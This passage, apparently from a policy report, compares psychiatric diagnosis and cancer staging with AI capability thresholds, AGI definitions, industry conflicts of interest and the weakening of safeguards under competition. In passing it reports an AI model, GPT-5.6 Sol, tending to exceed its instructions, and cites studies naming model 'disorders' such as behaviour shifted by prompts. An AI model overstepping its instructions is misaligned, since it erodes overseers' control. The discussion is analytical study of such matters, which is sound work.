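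No developer or outside group appears to have published such a comparison. Anthropic could have made one in February 2026, when it had just assessed Opus 4.6 under the old research threshold and was about to publish the new one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it assesses the model against both a Critical and a Tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Version 3.0 of the framework had no Tracked level, so a model that reached only Tracked would have had no rating before April 2026. But the report applies only one version of the framework, so it cannot show whether new wording for the Critical level would have changed the result.

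Even a careful comparison of two versions would not show whether staff had started applying the definitions more loosely, because the same people would apply both with their current habits. To detect that, a company could give its current staff the test results for a model from two or three years ago, with the name and date removed, and ask them to rate it under the version used at the time. Albertsen's team did much the same with biopsy slides. Experienced staff might recognise an old model from its scores, so outside assessors would probably do this better.

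## How a working category comes to be treated as a real entity

Reification is treating a category made for convenience as something found in nature. It tends to happen after years of use, when people forget that somebody chose the category's cut-off and so can no longer argue about where it belongs. *From diagnosis to dialogue* gives the example of teachers who see ADHD as the explanation for a pupil's behaviour. The pupil was diagnosed because of that behaviour, so saying that he fidgets because he has ADHD does little more than restate that he fidgets. *ADHD and reification* compares this to what logicians call the nominal fallacy, the belief that naming something explains it.

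### Hyman's account of the DSM

Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, describes how this happened to psychiatric diagnosis. Steven Hyman directed the NIMH, the US mental health institute, from 1996 to 2001, so he had overseen much of the research he was criticising. His argument has four steps:

1. A committee adopts explicit criteria so that clinicians will agree with one another.
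2. Funders, journals, regulators and insurers start to require those criteria.
3. Research accumulates about the categories that the criteria define.
4. The categories come to look natural, and few people test alternatives.

A committee can use an arbitrary number to get psychiatrists to agree on a diagnosis, and if the number proves useful, it is easy to mistake for a discovery. For schizophrenia, DSM-III required six months of continuous illness, while ICD-10 asks for only one month. Hyman writes that no evidence favoured six months, but the number was more precise than a word like "chronic". With the American rule, the large gap between American and British rates of schizophrenia disappeared. American psychiatrists had been including short illnesses, and some of the patients whom the new rule excluded turned out to have bipolar disorder, for which lithium was an effective treatment.

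The best-documented step is the spread of official requirements. Hyman recalls that panels judging NIMH grant applications almost always insisted on DSM criteria, and that journals generally did too. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, had already described such pressure from funders and editors. Nesse and Stein (2012), in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, add regulators and insurance companies to the list.

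These requirements could delay treatment. By the late 1990s, researchers knew that much of the lasting disability in schizophrenia came from poor working memory and other cognitive problems, which existing drugs barely helped. DSM-IV's criteria did not include these problems, so the US Food and Drug Administration held that it could not by itself accept them as a target for new drugs. The NIMH, the regulator, universities and drug companies had to hold a series of special meetings to find a way around this.

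Researchers then designed their studies around the categories. Many genetic studies of the period collected only enough information about each patient to assign a DSM diagnosis, which left little to reanalyse if the diagnosis was a poor way to group people. Reviewers often judged even animal experiments by how closely they resembled a DSM disorder. Kirmayer and Crafa (2014), in *What kind of science for psychiatry?*, argue that as evidence about a category accumulates, the category seems more solid and new categories become harder to develop.

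Some of that evidence may reflect how the manual divides disorders more than it reflects the patients. Many people qualify for several diagnoses at once, and *Psychiatric comorbidity* recounts Michael First's argument that this is mostly a by-product of splitting disorders into narrow types. A researcher who asks why depression and generalised anxiety so often occur together may be studying a distinction that a committee made. Kendell and Jablensky cite evidence that the two have a very similar genetic basis.

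The claim that official categories crowd out alternatives is harder to prove. Hyman calls the DSM "an unintended epistemic prison" and reports that researchers rarely tested other approaches. He was well placed to notice, but he gives no count of rejected proposals, and nobody can count the studies researchers never thought to propose. He also concedes that the genetic methods of the 1990s were inadequate, so genetic studies from that time might have failed even with perfect categories.

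Warnings in the manual did not stop people from treating its categories as real entities. The introduction to DSM-IV stated that it did not assume its categories were discrete entities, but Hyman doubted that many people read it. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* reports that Allen Frances and colleagues noted as early as 1990 that people were reifying the DSM-III criteria, even though most of the criteria rested on expert opinion. In its 2026 plan, the American Psychiatric Association concedes that the DSM's categories are not natural kinds, but Veldmeijer, Batstra and Van Os (2026), in *The DSM needs more than revision*, argue that the plan keeps the manual's underlying assumptions.

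Hyman thinks mental illness is real, not an invention of committees. About 1 per cent of people develop schizophrenia, compared with about 9 per cent of those with an affected brother or sister, and similar clusters of symptoms appear in many countries. The diagnosis reflects something real, though probably not with the boundaries the manual gives it.

### Useful categories without natural boundaries

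Psychiatrists can accept Hyman's argument and still keep a category that has no natural boundary, because a diagnosis can be useful without being valid. Kendell and Jablensky had drawn this distinction seven years earlier. They would call a diagnosis based on symptoms valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from neighbouring disorders and from normality. Suppose researchers score 1,000 people for depression from 0 to 20. If 800 score below 5, 190 score above 15 and only ten fall between, there is a natural gap where the diagnosis can begin. If the scores tail off smoothly, the researchers have to choose a cut-off themselves. Most attempts to find such gaps in psychiatry had failed, although Kendell and Jablensky thought that researchers had seldom run the right kind of study.

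A diagnosis without a gap can still have what they call utility. It may tell a doctor how an illness is likely to develop and which treatments may help. Utility comes in degrees and depends on the user, so the concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. They define "validity" more strictly than the rest of this report does, where a level is valid if it tracks an outcome such as survival. That looser sense is closer to their "utility".

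Kendell and Jablensky apply the distinction to research as well. Every study needs an explicit definition of its subjects so that others can repeat it. But they think a funder is rarely justified in demanding the official definition of an unproven syndrome, particularly in research on causes. The blame seems to belong with funders who make this demand. The six-month rule did little harm in the clinic, and it would have done less harm in research if grant panels had let researchers ignore it.

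### Two alternatives to the DSM

The NIMH developed its own alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), around 2010. RDoC starts from mental functions rather than diagnoses, and its first version listed five broad domains: responses to threat and loss, responses to reward, cognition, social processes, and arousal. Researchers can study each domain at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and self-reports. Nesse and Stein suggest that a team might group people, regardless of diagnosis, by the strength of the response in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear.

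RDoC gave researchers a way to get funding outside DSM categories, which answers Hyman's main complaint. It has not produced a set of diagnoses that doctors can use, nor did its designers promise one soon. Thomas Insel, who launched it as NIMH director, told Wired in 2017 that his 13 years of pushing neuroscience and genetics there, at a cost of perhaps $20 billion, had not reduced suicides or hospital admissions. He was judging far more than RDoC. Kirmayer and Crafa object more specifically that RDoC treats mental disorders as faults in brain circuits and neglects people's social lives. As they point out, panels of experts chose its domains, much as panels chose the DSM's categories, so researchers could come to treat "negative valence systems" as real entities just as easily as depression.

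The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), published by a research consortium in 2017, is still based on symptoms but groups them statistically. Symptoms that tend to occur together form narrow dimensions, and related dimensions form broad spectra. One spectrum, "internalising", covers much of depression and anxiety. A patient gets a score on each dimension instead of a yes or no. Work on HiTOP has produced questionnaires and a common framework for studies that cut across diagnoses. There is good evidence for using scores. A 2011 meta-analysis by Markon, Chmielewski and Miller found that continuous measures of mental illness were about 15 per cent more reliable than categorical ones and 37 per cent more valid. But HiTOP describes which symptoms go together without explaining why, and a doctor who has the scores must still decide whom to treat. Neither scheme has replaced the DSM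 in ordinary practice.

### What a cancer stage refers to

Oncologists find it easier to remember that their categories are conventions because they can examine what they classify. A tumour has a size whether or not anybody stages it. Hyman gives small cell lung cancer as an example of a disease that really is a separate category, and a pathologist can identify it under a microscope. Stage IIB, by contrast, is a convention. The ninth edition put the man with the 3 cm lung tumour in IIB instead of IIIA, but no one would say that he had a different disease, and researchers do not look for a gene for stage II.

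The T, N and M categories stay on record, so the findings are still available after a committee redefines the stages. A diagnosis of major depression alone does not record which five symptoms the patient had. A stage can still influence a doctor's choice of treatment more than it should, but anyone who suspects this can check the scan.

### Rival definitions of AGI

"AGI" has no equivalent of the scan. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the term does not refer to any single, stable thing, because rival definitions measure different things. The paper reconstructs a claim from public debate, that generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against five families of definition and a sixth position that rejects the exercise.

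| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on systems of 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | A composite of common claims | Can be yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic work replaced | OpenAI's charter | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale | "Levels of AGI" | "Emerging", below Competent |
| Match to human mental abilities | The Hendrycks score | No, with long-term memory a major gap |
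| Efficiency in learning new skills | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | No; the best competition entry solved 24% |
| Nothing | Sceptics of the term | No verdict |

These verdicts are too old to describe current models, but newer results cannot settle which column of achievements should count. Kendell and Jablensky write that if rival definitions of a syndrome pick out different patients, the syndrome probably has no natural boundary. By that standard, AGI looked like an arbitrary region of a continuum in 2025. The dispute could still stop mattering in practice if a future system met every definition, just as nobody argues over the five-symptom rule for a patient who has all nine symptoms.

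Wording also affects forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart even though the two ideas sound almost the same.

The paper scores each definition on whether it could settle a public dispute. "Levels of AGI" scores well on breadth and on stating the role of autonomy. It gets only partial marks for testability, for specifying which people it compares a system with, and for keeping a stable meaning over time. Aguilera Briones found no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks, and no outside verification or appeal. TNM has its faults, but it has committees whose job is to do this.

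Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other assessors would give the same marks. The partial marks are therefore as uncertain as one psychiatrist's diagnosis. The finding that "Levels of AGI" has no revision procedure is firmer, because any reader of the paper can check it.

The steps in Hyman's account have partly happened in reverse with AGI. Psychiatrists agreed on criteria before institutions relied on them, whereas companies attached consequences to AGI without agreed criteria. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, which OpenAI would declare and an independent panel would verify. This arrangement treated AGI as an event with a date. An amendment in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and removed technological milestones from the remaining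 payment terms.

Danger thresholds have written criteria and are less vulnerable to this confusion, but they could follow the DSM's path. If evaluators build tests mainly for the domains that companies list, they will gather most of their evidence there, and hazards outside the list will look minor because nobody has measured them. GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to exceed its instructions did not count towards its cyber rating, much as DSM-IV left cognitive problems out of its criteria for schizophrenia. People may also start to speak of a "High model" as if the level were a fixed property of the software, when it depends partly on the tools and effort that evaluators used.

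### General intelligence as a cluster

Reynolds, whose objection to equal weights came up earlier, suggests that general intelligence can be a real kind without having a sharp boundary. The idea comes from the philosophy of biology, where a species is described as a homeostatic property cluster. Its members share many traits, and mechanisms such as interbreeding and common ancestry keep those traits together. Hybrids blur the boundary, but the species is still more than a convenient label. Reynolds suggests that reasoning, memory and other abilities also form such a cluster, and that a generally intelligent system needs both the abilities and whatever keeps them working together under stress.

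Reynolds would therefore measure stability as well as performance, using three indices that each run from 0 to 1. The first measures whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a change in test conditions, the second whether the system remembers what it learned after one, three and seven days, and the third whether it corrects its errors over repeated attempts. He combines them with a geometric mean, so a system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.54, where an ordinary average would give 0.67.

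This account could explain why "general intelligence" is more than a list of tests. It does not supply a single level, because membership in a cluster is a matter of degree. A test of whether a system is truly intelligent is also a poor test of whether it is dangerous. Reynolds proposes three tiers of regulation, with cut-offs he calls illustrative, and the lowest requires a capability score above 60 per cent and a stability score above 0.75. A model with a capability score of 95 per cent and the example's stability score of 0.54 would fall outside even that tier, although a forgetful model might still help somebody make a weapon in one afternoon.

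There is also little evidence yet that the human cluster exists in machines. Reynolds's weights come largely from correlations between people's abilities, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which would be an extraordinary combination in a person. He predicts that models with poor lasting memory will reason worse when evaluators retest them on new problems after 72 hours. That seems likely to fail for an ordinary model whose parameters do not change, since it should reason equally well in both tests. To his credit, Reynolds states in advance which results would count against him, and he recommends abandoning or substantially revising the framework if its indices predict nothing useful.

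### Proposals to diagnose AI models

Some researchers now want to classify the faults of AI models as disorders. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, proposes a discipline with its own anatomy, diagnosis and treatment. Its conditions include "Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome", where the core is a model's trained weights and the shell is its instructions and surroundings. Jeong denies that this is anthropomorphism and argues that doctors and engineers both deal with a complex system whose insides they cannot observe directly.

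A companion paper, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), sets out a standard format for case reports and applies it to 20 cases. A shared format is a sensible idea because it would help engineers distinguish problems that look alike but need different repairs. For example, two models may both invent facts, one because of errors in its training data and the other because its instructions push it to answer however unsure it is.

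The names are riskier than the format. In the paper's main experiment, a model cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds of a trust game, but in about 20 per cent after it received competitive instructions. Jeong calls this "Shell-Induced Behavioral Override". An engineer could report that a model told to be aggressive became aggressive. Anyone who later explained such behaviour by saying that the model "has" the condition would commit the nominal fallacy.

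Jeong calls the classification "a working hypothesis, not a definitive taxonomy" and acknowledges that one research group documented all 20 cases, that only one case rests on a controlled experiment, and that no outside team has replicated any. Eight cases come from a single AI agent, largely from its self-reports. Four of the named conditions emerged from that agent, and Jeong accepts that they may be parts of one behavioural profile, which is the splitting problem that First described in psychiatry. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong describes the framework for treatment as "entirely theoretical". The DSM's history gives little reason to expect readers to remember such caveats once the names catch on.

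*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) argues that equating a machine's state with a human illness requires stronger evidence. Researchers often induce "anxiety" in a language model with a distressing story or a role, then give it a clinical questionnaire, but the answers may merely reflect the story or role. In the language-model studies that use psychiatric terms, the paper reports no states that arose from what had happened to a model and were not described in its input.

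Psychiatrists face a similar question about "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop during heavy use of chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) considers whether it should be a separate diagnosis, and sets out the argument that a chatbot may instead be a new source of stress in illnesses that doctors already recognise. The question is much easier to ask before funders and insurers have adopted the name.

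### Why policy still needs levels

We still need to draw lines. Kirmayer and Crafa report that when the DSM-5 committees considered replacing categories with dimensions, critics objected that scores would only postpone decisions about whether to label and whether to treat. A company with a full profile of a model's abilities still has to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. Levels also make promises checkable. If a developer promises particular protections at the High level, outsiders can see whether it applied them, but they could almost never show that it had broken a promise of safeguards "in proportion to the risk".

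People can use levels without treating them as real entities, as doctors do with blood pressure. The danger rises continuously, but doctors divide it into bands, each with its own response, from regular checks to stronger drugs. Hyman describes the choice of cut-offs as "a matter of policy", guided by data on who goes on to have heart attacks and strokes. The choice also depends on the available treatments. Experts revised the thresholds for treating high cholesterol partly because statins had proved safe and effective. Similarly, if a safeguard became cheap and barely inconvenienced legitimate users, an AI developer could reasonably apply it at a lower capability level, even without learning anything new about the danger.

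*Problem-sustaining patterns* makes the same point about psychiatry, that clinicians sometimes have to draw lines but need not believe the lines exist in nature. For AI, that means using a company's levels to judge whether it kept its commitments, without making researchers organise their work around them. A government institute could reserve part of its testing budget for hazards that no company's framework covers. Those tests would be the equivalent of the studies that Hyman's grant panels rarely approved.

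## How money and competition affect those who set thresholds

Once insurers, drug regulators and courts rely on a category, moving its boundary can earn or cost someone a lot of money. A lower cut-off for high blood pressure, for example, gives drug companies more customers for blood-pressure pills. In AI the financial interest is more direct, because the company that sells the model usually writes the threshold and decides whether the model has reached it. Psychiatry has the longest record of outsiders trying to measure these interests.

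### Industry ties on the DSM panels

Lisa Cosgrove, Sheldon Krimsky and their colleagues have counted financial ties to drug companies among contributors to three versions of the manual.

| Version | People counted | Where the information came from | Share with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-IV (1994) | 170 panel members | Published sources, such as disclosures in journals | 56% |
| DSM-5 (2013) | 29 task force members | Disclosure forms required by the American Psychiatric Association | 69% |
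| DSM-5-TR (2022) | 92 physicians based in the US | Open Payments, a federal database | 60% |

The first count, published in 2006, found that every member of the DSM-IV panels on mood disorders and on schizophrenia had financial ties to industry. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that the DSM-5 panels with the most ties were again those for conditions that doctors treat first with drugs. All seven members of the sleep disorders panel had ties, as did 83 per cent of the panel on psychotic disorders and 67 per cent of the one on mood disorders. The study also reported that ties were more common on the DSM-5 task force than on DSM-IV's, where 57 per cent of members had them.

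The American Psychiatric Association disputed Cosgrove and Krimsky's finding that 69 per cent of the DSM-5 task force had ties to the pharmaceutical industry. According to Psychiatric News' *Article Misrepresents Industry Ties of DSM Workers*, 72 per cent of the 153 people working on DSM-5 had reported no relationship with the industry in the previous year. Both figures can be right, because Cosgrove and Krimsky counted only the task force and included ties from the three years before each person joined, while the association counted everybody but only for the latest year.

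The association had a stronger case when it called the comparison with DSM-IV invalid. Compulsory forms reveal ties that a search of journals would miss, so the share of members with reported ties could have risen even if actual ties had not, much as better scans raise the share of cancers classed as late-stage. The association's research director, Darrel Regier, also complained that the count for DSM-IV included ties disclosed after the manual came out, which would make any increase look smaller. The trend between editions is therefore uncertain, but it is clear that most of the DSM-5 task force had recently had ties.

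In the third study, *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis, Diianni and colleagues looked up what companies had paid the American physicians who worked on the text revision. BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry* reports that 55 of the 92 physicians, or 60 per cent, received a total of $14.24 million between 2016 and 2019, 70 per cent of it for research. Much of this money went to a few people. According to The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual’s revision had pharma funding*, the 12 members of the group on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million, and one of them received $2.7 million. Aaron Mitchell, an oncologist who was not involved in the study, suspects that many of the others received no more than a free meal. The 60 per cent figure does not distinguish between a meal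 and a payment of millions.

### What disclosure and payment caps achieved

The DSM-5 rules let a panel member receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug company shares. Members had to declare their ties but not the amounts, and they could leave out unrestricted research grants. No member declared belonging to a speakers' bureau, a group of doctors a company hires to give talks about its product. Cosgrove and Krimsky searched the internet and found that 15 per cent of panel members had said elsewhere that they served on a company's speakers' bureau or advisory board. Cosgrove also pointed out, in an article for the American Association of University Professors, that members could return to industry work as soon as their term ended.

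For DSM-5-TR, the association set a lower cap of $5,000 for decision-makers, which seems to have held. Only two of the six task force members appear in Open Payments, with totals of $196.02 and $792.67 over the whole period. Almost all of the $14.24 million went to the people who drafted the chapters for them. The cap did not cover these people, though a committee reviewed their interests.

Disclosure alone may even do harm. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?*, a 2012 editorial in PLoS Medicine, raised this possibility about the DSM. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about this incentive, perhaps because the warning eased their consciences, and the volunteers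 did not discount the advice enough. Serving on a psychiatric panel is very different from advising on a jar of coins, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that a declared interest is harmless.

The American Psychiatric Association has its own financial interest in the DSM, which panel members' disclosure forms would not reveal. Khoury, Langer and Pagnini (2014), in *The DSM*, put its income from the manual at $5 million to $6 million a year, almost a tenth of its revenue. That income would give the association a reason to keep publishing new versions even if no panel member had ties to drug companies.

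Alan Schatzberg, who edited the movement disorders chapter and is a former president of the association, told The Transmitter that it would be hard or impossible to revise the manual without experts who have industry ties. Cosgrove and Krimsky propose that when no independent experts are available, those with ties could advise a panel but not vote. This seems a reasonable compromise, although an expert can steer a committee without voting.

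### Why a tie is not proof that a threshold moved

The broadest study of this kind, *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013), went beyond psychiatry and examined the most recent panel decisions on how to define 14 common conditions in the United States. Of 16 publications, ten widened the definition, one narrowed it and five had an unclear effect. None contained a rigorous assessment of the harm that widening might do. On the 14 panels with disclosure sections, an average of 75 per cent of members had industry ties, typically to seven companies each. On the panel that created "pre-hypertension", eight of the 11 members had ties to each of three companies that sold drugs for high blood pressure.

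These numbers can't show that money led panels to widen definitions, however damning they look. Nearly every panel had ties, so there was no group of independent panels to compare them with. Moynihan and colleagues say so themselves and point to a counterexample. The panel on anaemia in kidney disease had one of the higher rates of ties, at 88 per cent, yet it was the one that narrowed its definition. Panels also gave scientific reasons for widening, such as evidence that people with blood pressure just below the old cut-off were already at higher risk. A specialist who has spent 20 years on a disease may also want to diagnose more of it, even without a financial incentive.

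The study also allows a rough test of official advice. In 2009 and 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended that panels generally exclude people with conflicts of interest. Among panels that published in 2012, an average of 76 per cent of members had ties, compared with 74 per cent before, although the median number of companies per member fell from seven to four. These results give no sign that the advice succeeded, but they are weak evidence that it failed, because there were so few panels and some were at work before the advice appeared.

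### Premenstrual dysphoric disorder and the renaming of Prozac

The history of premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD) can be traced from committee discussions to television advertising. PMDD is a severe form of premenstrual syndrome (PMS) in which depression, anxiety or anger sets in before a woman's period and lifts soon after it starts. In 1987 DSM-III-R listed criteria for it, under another name, in an appendix for proposed diagnoses that needed more study. DSM-IV kept it in the appendix in 1994, but gave it its present name and added one symptom. To meet the DSM-IV criteria, a woman had to have at least five of 11 symptoms, including one of four mood symptoms, and they had to interfere markedly with her life. A doctor could make only a provisional diagnosis until the woman had recorded her symptoms daily for two cycles.

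Eli Lilly, which sold fluoxetine as Prozac, applied to sell it for PMDD as well. The transcript *Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (1999) records an official of the FDA, the US drug regulator, asking what it meant that the diagnosis was only in an appendix, and whether PMDD was distinct from depression. Jean Endicott, who later co-wrote the objection to DSM-5's standards for kappa, argued for Lilly that it was distinct. She said that the symptoms, unlike those of depression, stopped during pregnancy and after menopause, and that a large twin study had found the risks for premenstrual symptoms and major depression to be largely separate. She also said that 31 of 32 published studies of fluoxetine and similar drugs had found a benefit. She accepted that nobody had yet established whether there was a break between PMDD and ordinary PMS.

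The committee voted unanimously for approval. The FDA (2000) cited two double-blind trials, one with 320 patients and one with 19, and reported that the committee considered the diagnosis to have well-defined, accepted criteria. The committee also advised limiting the drug to women whose symptoms disrupted their work, school or social lives.

Lilly sold Prozac for premenstrual dysphoric disorder as Sarafem, in a pink and lavender capsule. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Ad Refuels Debate Over Severe PMS Disorder* (2001), Prozac had brought in more than $2.6 billion in 2000, and its patent was due to expire in August 2001, a date the company called "Year X". The new use was protected until 2007. MIT researchers had studied and patented it, according to MIT News. Lilly said it chose the new name because women did not think of their symptoms as depression and wanted a treatment with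 its own identity. By the end of January 2001, the company had spent more than $33 million on promoting Sarafem, which had brought in about $19 million in sales.

A television advertisement for Lilly's drug showed a woman struggling with a shopping trolley and suggested that viewers who thought they had PMS might have PMDD. The FDA objected that it was aimed at women with ordinary PMS, and Lilly withdrew it. *Disease Mongering in Drug Promotion* (Mintzes, 2006) cites a survey of young women in which about 6 per cent met the criteria for PMDD and another 19 per cent came close, so a company that could sell to both groups would have about four times as many customers. The European regulator refused to approve the drug for PMDD because it expected women with milder symptoms to get the diagnosis by mistake.

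Lilly's money did not shape the wording of the criteria, which had hardly changed since 1987, and Prozac reached the American market only at the end of that year. But the advertising risked leading doctors and patients to apply the criteria more freely, which is threshold creep without any new wording. DSM-5 moved PMDD into the main manual in 2013. Eight of the 12 members of its mood disorders panel had industry ties, but the protection for Sarafem had been due to end six years earlier, so Lilly had little left to gain from the decision.

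Doubts about premenstrual dysphoric disorder remain. Naik, Nidhi and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic validity of premenstrual dysphoric disorder*, judge that its biological basis is still unclear. But Reilly (2026), in *Premenstrual dysphoric disorder and exacerbation of affective and psychotic disorders*, reports that 3.2 per cent of women have the disorder when they chart their symptoms daily, far fewer than have PMS, and that effective treatments exist. The daily chart is probably the best defence against overselling, because a woman persuaded by an advertisement that she has the disorder would still need two months of symptom records to confirm it.

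### How a commercial test entered breast cancer staging

Oncologists have faced a version of this problem since the eighth edition of the American staging manual added tumour biology to the criteria for breast cancer stages. One addition is a commercial test, Oncotype DX, which measures the activity of 21 genes in a tumour and converts the result into a recurrence score from 0 to 100. According to *The comparison of the anatomic stage and pathological prognostic stage*, the score affects staging only for T1 or T2 tumours that have oestrogen receptors and no excess of HER2, with no cancer in the lymph nodes and no distant spread. If such a tumour scores below 11, its prognostic stage after surgery is IA, even if it is 45 mm across.

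The evidence for this was good. In the TAILORx trial, 1,626 women with scores of 10 or less had hormone therapy without chemotherapy, and after five years about 99 per cent were free of distant recurrence. *Integration of Ki-67 index into AJCC 2018 staging provides additional prognostic information* notes that the manual rated the evidence for Oncotype DX as level I, the highest grade, and the evidence for three rivals, MammaPrint, EndoPredict and Breast Cancer Index, as level II.

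Accounts differ on what this meant for the rivals. *Prognostic Cancer Gene Expression Signatures* describes five commercial tests, including those three, as able to move a low-risk tumour of any size into stage I. The manual's text puts such tumours in the same prognostic category as the smallest ones, whichever of the five tests a hospital uses, but the table that assigns the official stage has a row only for Oncotype DX. A woman with a low-risk MammaPrint result could have the same outlook as a woman with a low Oncotype DX score, yet be assigned a higher stage.

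The rule favoured the company whose trial reported first. MammaPrint's large randomised trial, MINDACT, was published in August 2016, only a few months before the manual. The choice was defensible, since a committee has to stop reading at some point, and the quality of the trial explains the decision without suspecting the panel. The rule still had a commercial effect, because hospitals that wanted a result they could use for staging had a reason to buy one brand. The cut-off also came from the trial. Oncotype DX's original low-risk group included scores up to 17, but the TAILORx researchers chose 10 to be cautious, so the cut-off in the staging table does not mark the score at which the danger begins.

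*Oncotype DX breast cancer recurrence score can be predicted* points out that most breast cancer patients in the world cannot get or afford these tests. Two women with identical tumours can therefore have different stages if only one of them can pay for the test.

The committee had to correct its new breast tables in January 2018, the month the edition came into use. The revised chapter has separate prognostic tables for staging before and after surgery, and Oncotype DX counts only in staging after surgery. The correction concerned how the tables combined their factors and is not evidence of commercial pressure. It does show that a committee with registry data and no product to defend can admit a mistake quickly.

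### Which way the incentives point in AI

Drug companies usually gain when a disease category widens. Whether an AI company gains from a high rating depends on what the scale measures. A high rating for general ability attracts investors, customers and staff, while a high rating for danger brings security costs, delays and limits on who may buy the model. The same company can therefore want one model to look close to AGI in a pitch to investors and safely below High in a system card.

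Companies can also benefit from rating a model as dangerous. A company that warns that its model is too dangerous to release also signals how powerful the model is, which is partly why sceptics doubted the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. Companies also sometimes rate against their interests, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra Critical even though the definition was loose enough to dispute.

### The AGI clause

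For years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, tied money to a general capability level. Under the original terms, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI wanted such powerful technology to serve humanity and not one shareholder. But the clause also let OpenAI end valuable rights of Microsoft's by announcing that a system had reached AGI.

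Microsoft wanted a precise definition of AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed to define it as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This threshold is far easier to check than "most cognitive tasks", but it measures income rather than capability, so a mediocre system with a billion subscribers might meet it and a brilliant one that its owner gave away would not.

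The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel to confirm AGI, which took the decision away from the party with the most to gain. It also lowered the stakes by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI, but the April 2026 amendment ended that link between AGI and payment.

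The best solution was to stop tying money to the level, because then nobody has a financial reason to argue about whether a system qualifies. Danger thresholds can't be separated from their consequences in this way. They exist to trigger safeguards, so somebody will always have a reason to dispute them.

### What happens to a threshold when a rival ignores it

Competition can lead a company to weaken its safeguards even if the definition of a capability level stays the same. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. A footnote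 in Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly said that the company might lower its safeguards in such a case, and would then openly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

The reasoning is that if anyone can already download a model that helps make a weapon, a second one adds little risk, so restricting it protects few people and loses its owner customers. But every developer can reason this way. Suppose one company's safeguards block 90 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 50 per cent. The first company drops to 60 per cent, still above the rival. A third company at 80 per cent can now cite two competitors and drops to 65. The public is less safe, even though both companies have kept their promise to do better than the weakest competitor. OpenAI's check on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but the company carries it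 out itself.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. A pause would also have been very expensive, since the company had raised $30 billion that month.

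Critics answer that a promise to stop matters most when others are racing, and that this one lapsed under those conditions. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement also accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. On this view, Anthropic is partly responsible for the competition it faces.

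Anthropic's argument is coherent, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little. But the argument depends on the company's estimates about itself, including how much good it does by staying at the front of AI development. Anthropic may be right, but it is badly placed to know, as is a psychiatrist who says that industry money has never influenced a diagnosis.

### Proposals for outside verification

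In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes taking part of the decision away from companies. It lists ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, independent verification of safety claims, and any power to halt a release. The AI Security Institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models, and the committee warns that this guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

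This rightly puts the decision with people who don't sell the models. Its reach is limited, however, because the committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The committee also hopes that Britain will become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which means testing and certifying systems. A country that earns money from testing has an interest in more of it, and perhaps in pleasing the companies that pay for it.

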